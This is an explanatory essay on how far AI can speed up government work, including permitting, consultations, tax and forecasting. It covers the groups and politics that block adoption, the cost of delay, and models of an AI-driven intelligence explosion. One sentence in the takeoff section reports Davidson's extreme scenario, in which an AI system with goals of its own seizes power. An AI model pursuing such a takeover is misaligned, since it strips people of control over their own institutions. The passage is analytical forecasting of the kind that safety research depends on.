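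The remaining work is administration, such as reading meters, sending bills and finding illegal connections. AI could do much of this work, and Phnom Penh's experience suggests that the work matters. In 1993 the Cambodian capital's water utility lost 72% of its water to leaks and theft. A new director, Ek Sonn Chan, installed meters, dismissed corrupt staff and cut off powerful customers who refused to pay. With help from foreign donors, the utility reduced its losses to about 6% by 2008. Software could have found some of the thefts sooner, but Chan would still have needed political backing to disconnect an army officer. Fukuyama is right that a better plan doesn't create authority or trust, but he underestimates how much of carrying out a policy is routine office work.

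### Where does the time go?

Several different things can delay an official decision, and AI affects each differently.

| Part of the delay | Kind of limit | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting | Technical and organisational | Do much of the work, if staff can check it |
| Too few staff | Organisational, or institutional if legislators won't fund more | Let each reviewer handle more cases |
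| Legal duties to consult | Institutional | Summarise the replies |
| Lawsuits | Institutional | Find weaknesses in a decision, for either side |
| Conflicting interests | Political | Suggest compromises |

Most measured results concern reading and drafting. A US federal environmental impact statement usually takes two to four years, according to a researcher at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). PNNL and OpenAI tested AI agents on 102 drafting tasks from published statements (*PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks*, PNNL, 2026). The 19 specialists involved estimated that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time (OpenAI, 2026).

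If drafting takes half of a three-year review, cutting drafting time by 15% shortens the review by less than three months. OpenAI expects approval times to fall from months to weeks, which would require a much larger saving. The test used GPT-5, and newer models could presumably save more, but even instant drafting would leave 18 months in this example. The test was also easier than real work because the agents received the relevant documents. OpenAI warns that models may not detect an outdated source unless someone prompts them to check.

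Larger models may not fix every weakness. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,521 items drawn from real environmental enforcement in China. Medium-sized models did nearly as well as the best ones on structured tasks, and larger models did not reliably reason better from evidence.

### Why a small saving can shorten a long queue

Saving a few minutes per case matters more when an office is short of staff. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, an office handles one case at a time, and both arrivals and handling times vary at random. If λ cases arrive each week and the office can decide μ, the average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is

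1 / (μ − λ)

| Cases arriving per week | Cases the office can decide per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 1 week |
| 19 | 22 | 2.3 days |
| 19.8 | 20 | 5 weeks |
| 21 | 22 | 1 week |

Making reviewers 10% faster cuts the wait by two thirds, but the gain disappears if applicants respond by filing about 10% more cases. If cases arrive faster than reviewers can process them, the backlog grows without limit.

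Before Honolulu's permit office adopted CivCheck, an AI program that compares building plans with the rules, reviewers spent about 60 to 90 minutes on each plan, according to Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu’s housing permits* (2025). Yet the State of Hawaii reports that permits for the city's own projects took an average of 374 days in 2023. Public projects are often more complicated than houses, but even several long reviews wouldn't take a year, so the plans must have spent most of that time waiting for review or back with the applicant for corrections.

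The office's director told StateScoop that the technology had helped cut residential review times by roughly 60%. The city had also replaced its old permit software and switched to electronic plans, so CivCheck doesn't account for the whole reduction. *From ‘screaming into the void’ to quicker turnarounds* (Hollie, 2026) found from city data that permitting in Pittsburgh sped up after the mayor promised to streamline the process. Political attention may explain some of Honolulu's improvement too.

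Seattle tested the same program, CivCheck, between March and October 2025. It was right in 87% of its checks for missing documents and 92% of its checks against design rules, but the City of Seattle (2026) concluded that coverage mattered as much as accuracy. Applicants save the most time when they avoid an entire round of review. If a plan has five errors and the program has an 80% chance of finding each one, it finds all five only about a third of the time, and otherwise a reviewer still has to send the plan back. The city therefore recommended starting with checks for completeness, where it expected a larger effect.

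Any city can buy such software, so lasting differences between cities probably have other causes. *Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?* (D'Amico, Soltas and Wang, 2026) compares permit records from 60 US cities. A typical 20-unit apartment building takes 4.6 years to complete in cities such as Los Angeles and New York, and two years in cities such as Phoenix. Permits account for 30 to 43% of the difference between the slowest and fastest cities. In this example, that is about 9 to 13 months, so matching the fastest permit offices would make a 4.6-year project 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Permits have also taken steadily longer since 2000, even though office software has improved greatly.

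### Consultation and lawsuits

AI can also speed up the reading of responses to public consultations. In a trial for two councils around Cambridge, England, a program called PlanAI summarised the responses to three consultations in 16 minutes. Doing this by hand took 18.5 hours, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a UK government blog. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) also mentions more than 60 hours of planners' time. Either saving is useful, but residents still need several weeks to respond, and only a rule change can shorten that period.

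Lawsuits over environmental reviews can take longer than the reviews. The Breakthrough Institute examined 387 such cases in US federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022. On average, a case ended 4.2 years after the review it challenged, although the agencies won about 80% of the time. Agencies could use AI to check a review for gaps before anyone sues, but opponents can use it to look for the same gaps.

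In Persuasion's *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, Fukuyama calls the American system a "vetocracy". Since the 1960s, companies, unions, homeowners and charities have gained ways to stop projects they dislike. An agency with better analysts would still have to get past each of these groups.

### Tax and benefits

A tax office can look for undeclared property without anyone's consent. In 2022 French officials used AI to find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs of nine départements, which brought in about €10 million in tax. That is a tiny amount for France, but it is some evidence against Fukuyama's claim that AI can't come up with resources.

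Automation can also remove checks that protected people. From 2015, Australia's government calculated welfare debts by comparing recipients' reported income with their annual tax records, assuming they had earned the same amount every fortnight. The scheme, known as Robodebt, wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It didn't use modern AI, but better software wouldn't have made it lawful. Its main failing was that the government had dropped much of the slow work of checking each debt.

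### How could the Hurricane Center move so quickly?

The US National Hurricane Center began trying Google DeepMind's AI model in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind just changed hurricane forecasting forever with new AI model* (2025) reports that informal talks had started only about 18 months earlier. Forecasters were using the model in official forecasts before the hurricane season ended.

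DeepMind's model did well from the start. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. The National Hurricane Center's own forecast of the storm's strength was better than the model's. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, written after the 2025 season, the official forecast beats any single model. But Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts of storm tracks for a second season.

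Several conditions made this quick adoption possible. Forecasters learn within days whether a hurricane forecast was right, so the center could test the model on many storms in one season. They already combined several models and had decades of experience adding new ones. They could use the AI as one more source of advice and still make the decision themselves, so a bad prediction did less harm. Google supplied the forecasts and ran the website that displays them, under a research agreement with the center's parent agency, according to NOAA.

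There was also hardly anyone to object. The center doesn't have to consult the public before it changes a forecasting method, and no forecaster lost a job because of the change. A permit office, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether it approved a bad building, and each of its decisions has a winner and a loser. Even with hurricanes, the forecast is the quick part, and local officials still have to order an evacuation and persuade people to leave.

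### Objections for £45

AI has also made it cheap to oppose a decision. In Britain, one company sells AI-written objections to building projects for £45 and another for £99, as The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* reports. Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a Midlands resident who sent more than 500 emails about one housing project, all apparently written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page report on the developer's 35-page transport statement.

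Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* reports that the head of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to a London nightclub from invented neighbours. The court gave him a conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £85 plus a small surcharge, little more than the price of a few AI-written letters.

English councils are supposed to decide applications on planning grounds, so a thousand copies of an objection should count no more than one. But an official has to read them to know they are copies. At five minutes each, the Manchester objections would take 132 hours, more than three weeks of one person's work. A program like PlanAI could sort them in minutes. It would help less with false legal citations, which somebody has to check, and least with an objection that is correct. A resident who could never have afforded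 a planning consultant may use AI to find a real flaw in a project, which then takes longer because the council is properly considering the objection.

These cases are striking, but the overall increase is harder to measure. Peters reports that freedom of information requests rose by 6% in one English council and 7% in another, which could have happened without AI. The Local Government Ombudsman told him that people were using AI more in legal challenges, but gave no numbers. But in an office already near capacity, a rise of a few per cent is enough to make the queue much longer.

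Agencies can make rules to limit what people send them. After one researcher submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, the US National Institutes of Health limited each researcher to six a year from September 2025. Some British councils are considering word limits, or asking residents to explain their complaints in person. But councils can't refuse to read objections, because residents have a legal right to make them. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether legislators let agencies use AI to process submissions.

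### Can AI help people agree?

The largest experiment on AI as a mediator is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the draft with the best combined ranking, criticised it and received a revised version.

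Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that AI can outperform a professional mediator. More importantly, nobody had to give anything up, and it is much easier to agree on a paragraph about water policy than to agree to pay a higher water bill.

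AI systems can also bargain on people's behalf. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for AI agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. Warm agents generally got better results, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. These negotiations were also simulated, and no union members could reject the deal.

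Some American cities have used AI in real public consultations. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, and a citizens' assembly then agreed on 22 recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much the AI contributed and how much came from residents meeting to discuss the land. Bowling Green, Kentucky, collected the views of nearly 8,000 people on what they wanted over the next 25 years, but they could answer without deciding who would pay for it.

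A government also has to run these processes well, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to do so. Even a fair summary may persuade nobody if residents suspect that officials adjusted it or chose the questions. This technology might make up for low state capacity, but a government needs some capacity to use it.

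### Will weak administrations catch up?

Governments with few trained staff could gain the most from AI, much as the least experienced agents gained the most in call centres. An inspector in a poor district could get advice that previously only a ministry in the capital could give.

Experiments with simpler technology support some of this hope. James Dzansi and colleagues gave some property tax collectors in Ghana a tablet that helped them find buildings, and compared them with collectors who worked as before. Those with tablets delivered 27% more bills and collected 103% more money. The tablet didn't need AI, but AI could make the kind of information it supplied cheaper to produce.

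In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) expect the gap between countries' institutions to widen. They compare AI with the Black Death, which raised the value of labour across Europe. Workers in the west gained power, while lords in the east held wages down and strengthened serfdom. AI could likewise magnify existing differences. The United States and China hold more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people still lack internet access. Nagar and Eaves expect the most divergence if AI improves fast and stays concentrated in a few countries, and much less if it improves slowly and spreads quickly. They also point out that India reached millions of people with a digital payment system it built without copying richer countries.

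Their argument relies on scenarios rather than measurement, but earlier technologies give it some support. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but the gap in how heavily rich and poor countries use them has grown. Similarly, every official could have a chatbot on their phone and still get little use out of it if the land records it needs are on paper, or if nobody acts on what it finds.

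Whether a government uses such tools well also depends on who loses from them. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied identity cards with fingerprint checks for people receiving public wages and pensions in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state introduced the cards at randomly chosen times across areas with 19 million people. Payments became faster and officials stole less, even though the rollout was incomplete. But the state government nearly scrapped the cards after complaints, largely from people who had profited from the old system. In the researchers' survey, most recipients said they preferred the cards, and this helped save them.

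## Will profit and rivalry between countries remove the barriers?

The people who wanted to scrap Andhra Pradesh's identity cards were outnumbered but nearly succeeded. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group can often beat a much larger one.

### Why do the few beat the many?

Suppose a state lets only licensed practitioners write wills, and repealing the rule would save each of the state's five million households $40 a year but cost each of the 5,000 practitioners $20,000 a year. Households would save $200 million in total and practitioners would lose $100 million, so the state as a whole would gain. But hardly anyone will spend an afternoon at the legislature to save $40, while a practitioner would gladly pay a lobbying group $1,000 a year to protect $20,000. Together, the practitioners would have $5 million a year to spend on keeping the rule.

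Households struggle to organise because each would enjoy the saving whether or not it had helped to win it. Olson's own summary, the dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008), explains that each member gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Large groups organise only if they can reward or punish members individually. A union can do this if only its members may work at a factory, and a medical association can if it controls certification and referrals. Physicians and lawyers usually organised before manual workers did. Consumers, the unemployed and people hoping to enter a trade hardly ever organise.

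This predicts that these professions will resist AI skillfully, because it threatens their work. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for paperwork. The state's association of social workers supported the law. There was also a safety argument for the law, since chatbots had given some distressed people dangerous advice.

Olson's theory predicts much less resistance when AI takes work from people who have not been hired yet. A law firm's partners can give trainees' work to AI and keep the savings, and would-be trainees have no association to object for them. The prediction fits the American payroll data on young workers, though AI may not be the only cause of that pattern.

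AI companies are also a small group with a lot at stake. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Olson's theory explains why households lose to practitioners, but it doesn't predict who wins when both sides are rich and organised.

### Insiders and outside competition

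*Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) models an economy in which a group of workers or other suppliers in each industry controls the existing way of producing, and every firm that uses it has to buy from that group. The group keeps better methods out and also uses the old ones inefficiently. In the model, ending this arrangement could roughly triple output without any extra labour or capital. Economists had usually estimated that monopolies reduced a country's output by a few per cent at most, because they counted mainly the sales lost to high prices.

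That number comes from a model, but there are real cases of the mechanism. *The wealth of nations depends on how open they are* (New York Times, 2001) describes one from the two economists' later book. In the early twentieth century, strikes stopped Indian textile mills from giving each worker more looms, and high tariffs kept out cheaper foreign cloth. Between 1920 and 1938, productivity in the mills rose only a third as much as in Japan.

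Without the tariff, customers would have bought Japanese cloth and the strikers would have had little left to protect. *Breaking Down the Barriers to Technological Progress* (Schmitz and Miller, 1997) gives an American example. When the world price of iron ore fell in the early 1980s, the United States kept its market open. Minnesota's mines doubled their output per worker fairly quickly, partly by changing work practices and without much new machinery.

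House building had no such competition, because few people imported finished walls from towns with different building codes. Engineers had found that builders could safely space wall studs further apart, which saved timber and labour and cost nothing to introduce. The method spread very slowly, and the economists whom Schmitz and Miller cite thought construction workers had probably put pressure on the officials in charge of the codes.

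If this theory is right, barriers to AI will fall first in work that customers can buy from elsewhere, such as translation, software and bookkeeping, and last longest in work that must be done in person under local rules, such as surgery or a court hearing. Chatbots complicate this distinction, since a patient can ask one for a diagnosis even if the medical board disapproves. Market size also matters. Desmet and Parente argue that a better technology is less likely to reduce workers' earnings in a large market, so workers there have less reason to resist it.

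### When do rulers block a technology?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that the prospect of losing money can't fully explain why powerful groups block new technology. Such a group could let the technology in, keep its power and take a share of the gains. It will refuse mainly if the change would also cost it that power. They call this the political replacement effect.

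The table shows the idea with invented numbers. A ruler takes $10 billion a year from the economy, or $12 billion if a new technology is introduced, but gets nothing after losing office.

| Ruler's position | Chance of staying in power without the technology | With it | Expected income without it | With it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 99% | 97% | $9.9bn | $11.6bn | Allow |
| Somewhat secure | 90% | 70% | $9.0bn | $8.4bn | Block |
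| Facing strong rivals | 50% | 60% | $5.0bn | $7.2bn | Allow |

The ruler in the last row has to deliver growth to survive. Only the ruler in the middle row, who is fairly safe but could be overthrown after an upheaval, does better by blocking change. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Britain's landowners, who kept their political power, accepted industry even though it reduced the value of their land. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that railways and factories would bring revolution. By 1913, Britain's industrial output per person was nearly six times Russia's.

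Foreign threats can change a ruler's mind. Russia began to industrialise in earnest after losing the Crimean War, and Japan did so after American warships forced it to open its ports.

The theory predicts that a government that fears its own people will welcome AI in factories, policing and the army, but restrict AI that helps its opponents to organise. China roughly fits this pattern. Its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, while its government has set ambitious targets for AI use in industry. Elected leaders in rich democracies mostly fit the last row, so the theory predicts that they will favour growth, but only if voters notice it and give them credit.

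### What would a year's delay cost?

People who expect the barriers to give way usually argue that delay becomes too expensive. American output is about $30 trillion a year. The table compares a one-year delay to AI that would have added 1% to output with the same delay to AI that would have added 20%.

| | 1% forgone | 20% forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost in the first year | $300 billion | $6 trillion |
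| Loss per person | About $900 | About $18,000 |
| Share of the gain needed to pay $200 billion in compensation | 67% | 3% |

If the country then follows the same path one year late, it loses at least as much again in every later year. The last row assumes a barrier that protects a million professionals, who would each lose $200,000 a year if it were removed. To compensate them in full, the government would need most of the smaller gain but only a tiny share of the larger one.

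The comparison makes the larger gain look better than it is, because AI that adds 20% to output in a year would probably displace far more than a million people. American workers earn roughly $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits. If AI reduced that by 30%, fully compensating them would cost $4.5 trillion, or three quarters of the gain.

No single vote would produce the $6 trillion either. If permits for power lines, rules for hospitals and consent for new factories can each limit growth on their own, removing one barrier achieves little while the others remain. A politician who challenges doctors would get all of their anger and only a small part of the credit for faster growth.

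### Could governments hold back explosive growth?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections, including regulation, to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. They judged regulation "unlikely" to prevent such growth, though they accepted that it could delay it. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even.

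Regulators have some advantages. Training an advanced AI model takes huge data centres, which are easy to find and inspect. Governments could limit large training runs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts or hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. A large and visible accident might frighten people into supporting such rules.

They counter that the rules would have to hold nearly everywhere for decades, even though governments would be giving up enormous wealth and possibly a decisive military advantage. Limits on training would also become harder to enforce as methods improved. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁷ operations to train would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ six years later, far below a limit set at the original figure. Even if halving took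 16 months, as a slower estimate suggests, the requirement would fall more than twentyfold over the same six years.

The main historical example is England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s tried to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about permits and licences. The English bans failed because foreign buyers paid for smuggling. A hospital can't smuggle in an AI surgeon, because it operates openly and can lose its licence, and cheaper training doesn't change that. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is therefore stronger against limits on building AI than against limits on using it in particular jobs.

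They also expect AI regulation to resemble the control of nuclear weapons more than that of nuclear power, since governments want AI and nuclear weapons for similar reasons. Arms control is imperfect, as they say, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have them by the 1970s. If controls on AI worked as well, they would slow its spread considerably.

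### Does competition between countries select for adopters?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats political backlash as one of several possible obstacles between human-level AI and systems far beyond it. The paper says a serious accident could make further development politically impossible even if it remained technically possible. But competition might override the backlash through what the paper calls "military–economic adaptationism". Countries that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence or disappear. Over time, adopters come to run more of the world, whatever the effect on human welfare.

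The argument from selection between countries is stronger than the one from cost, because selection doesn't require any government to be wise or even to want the technology. It also fits the cases of Russia and Japan. But selection can be very slow. In the figures that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce, China's industrial output per person fell from 8 to 3 between 1750 and 1913, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. China lost wars and territory in that period, but it still existed at the end.

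Refusing a technology also sometimes does too little economic harm for competition to force a change of policy. European governments have kept genetically modified crops off nearly all their fields since the 1990s, while American farmers use them for more than 90% of their maize and soya. Europe imports modified soya for its animals and has not visibly declined as a result. Whether refusing AI would do as little harm depends on how much AI turns out to be worth, which is the original point of dispute.

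Military rivalry also puts much more pressure on some barriers than on others. The Pentagon told a court that it needed xAI's chatbot, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown in AI development because of China. Military leaders have no comparable reason to care about rules on who may write a will or how far apart the studs in a wall should be, so a country could have the most advanced military AI in the world and still take four years to permit a block of flats.

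All the leading countries might also restrict AI together, in which case none would fall behind. Genewein and colleagues call such agreement "elusive, perhaps unrealistic". Governments have managed to agree on restricting human reproductive cloning, but it offered little money and no military advantage. Countries would be much more tempted to break an agreement on AI.

Not every barrier protects insiders. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology's dangers partly by using it more widely, which it can't undo, and partly by waiting. The firm doesn't bear all the harm it might cause, so it may expand too fast. The best safeguard in the model is a cap on the technology's growth in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It is also the only such safeguard that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.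 This suggests that a well-designed limit could last because it keeps serving the public, although the regulator in the model faces no lobbyists.

### Public opinion and the dockworkers

Few Americans want AI to develop faster. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, so the argument about rivalry with China has less effect on voters than on presidents.

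Public opinion about AI varies between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Polls like this don't measure how much people would give up to slow AI-driven change, and many who worry about AI use it anyway. Still, politicians who defend barriers to AI are unlikely to lose votes for doing so at present.

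Dockworkers with similar worries have won limits on automation in their contracts. In October 2024 the union on the American east and Gulf coasts closed ports from Maine to Texas with a three-day strike. The agreement its members approved in February 2025 raises wages by 62% over six years and keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes if they guarantee jobs alongside them. Trump had backed the union, saying that the savings from automation were nowhere near worth the harm to workers. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, more than 30 years before the strike.

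On the west coast, the dockworkers' union accepted automation in its 2008 contract in return for better benefits and a claim to the work of maintaining the machines. Terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated. East coast ports had access to the same technology, and their dockworkers had similar power to shut them down, but their union won its pay rise without having to accept automation.

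### The fight over state AI laws

American states adopted about a hundred measures on AI in 2025. AI companies complained that they would have to follow fifty different sets of rules, and their allies in Washington said this would help China. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, although by Olson's reasoning the campaign for it was promising, since a few rich companies had a great deal to gain. The ban's opponents were organised too, and many of them already held office. State officials of both parties had objected to losing their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a weaker version and then withdrew her support, partly because she feared for children's safety online and for a state law that protects musicians from AI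 copies of their voices.

Congressional leaders tried again in the autumn but left the idea out of the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An order can't repeal a state law, so the government has to win these cases one at a time. Even if it won them all, most of the barriers discussed so far would remain, including medical licences, zoning and union contracts.

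### Do the people who can say no share in the gain?

The cases on each side have something in common.

| Who could refuse | What they stood to gain by agreeing | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| British landowners, 19th century | They kept their power and could tax industry | Accepted industrialisation |
| West coast dockworkers, 1960 and 2008 | Guaranteed pay, pensions, maintenance work | Accepted machines |
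| Governments and drug regulators, 2020 | An end to the pandemic | Authorised vaccines within a year |
| Indian mill workers, 1920s and 1930s | Little | Went on strike against extra looms |
| East coast dockworkers, 2025 | Little beyond the rise they won anyway | Kept the ban on full automation |
| Residents near planned data centres, 2026 | Some tax revenue, but noise and possibly higher bills | Voted against them |

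Whether a barrier falls seems to depend less on the size of the total gain than on whether the people who can block the change get a share of it. Residents have voted against data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. If the people who can block a change get no share, the barrier usually lasts until someone finds a way round them, as shippers did when the London dockers refused containers and as AI developers do when they build in another county. Such a pattern is easy to find in cases chosen with hindsight, however, and money won't win over some opponents, such as voters who fear losing control of AI.

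Governments can deliberately share gains. Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. It gives voters who don't work in the oil industry a reason to tolerate drilling. A tax on AI profits could fund a similar dividend. But in 2016, when oil revenue was low, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, and residents could do little about it.

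Acemoglu and Robinson think rulers block change because nobody can credibly promise to keep paying them once they have lost power. Workers whom AI might replace face the same problem. A strike is only a threat while employers need the strikers, so a profession that lets AI take over most of its work may be unable to enforce the promises it got in return. Its members have good reason to demand money or shares up front, and to keep AI out of their work until they get them.

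## Do these limits apply to AI research and to robot-built industry?

Researchers at AI companies are automating their own jobs, and few of them object. Many own shares in their employer, which gives them a stake in the gains that other workers struggle to get. The companies also need hardly anyone's permission. A hospital may have to wait for a regulator before it uses a diagnostic system, but an AI company can use a new model on its own code the day the model finishes training.

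*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives more reasons to expect AI to automate AI research before most other work. The work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and senior staff at Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper.

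### Capability without impact

If institutions slow the economy but not AI research, a capability takeoff could happen without an impact takeoff. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures the two separately. His main measure of capability takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by pay, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. One of his measures of impact takeoff is the time for world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

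| | Slow impact | Fast impact |
|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | AI improves and spreads over decades, as electricity did | AI improves over decades, but much of its effect arrives at once |
| Fast capability | Laboratories soon have superhuman systems, but permits, licences and equipment hold back their use for decades | Research and the economy both speed up within a few years |

The top right case requires only that better systems spread faster. Suppose three increasingly capable systems appear in 2028, 2032 and 2036, and firms need twelve years to adopt the first, eight for the second and four for the third. All three then change the economy in 2040. In Davidson's extreme example, regulation blocks almost all economic use of AI until a system with goals of its own seizes power.

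Physical limits could also separate the two takeoffs. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output at most about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same. That limit is far higher than the 19% increase in Jones and Tonetti's calculation.

Surveys may not show which combination experts expect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say the later forecast also depends on economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. The 69-year gap therefore mostly shows how much a question's wording affects the answer.

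### When does the feedback loop accelerate?

An intelligence explosion would begin with AI doing more of the research that produces better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. More efficient software would then let the same computers run even more AI researchers.

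The opposing force is that ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the simplest version of the mathematics. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and A is the efficiency of its software. The speed at which A rises is then

k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help (less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work), and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

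The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took six months and extra researchers caused no duplication.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 1.6 months | 10 days |

The last two values of r are the lowest and highest central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited. Davidson and Tom Houlden also modelled the loop in 2025, letting r fall as software approaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that the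 loop would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

Those calculations assume full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines the period when people still do some of the tasks, and finds that two conditions have to hold. AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough, or the remaining human tasks become weak links. It also has to become more efficient fast enough, or a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and the outcome depends on the lower one.

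Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for the spread to new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition is barely met. The plausible range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which could make an explosion less likely.

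### Experiments, data and training time

Testing ideas takes computing power, so a thousand AI researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting. Chan and colleagues report that the limited evidence rules out an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments predict what will work at large scale, laboratories can avoid much of this limit. Researchers already make some such predictions from very small models, but nobody knows how reliable they will be for new kinds of ideas.

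Data could also be a limit, because the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. Biology has no such check, so a model might become superhuman at programming long before it can reliably predict what a drug will do in a patient.

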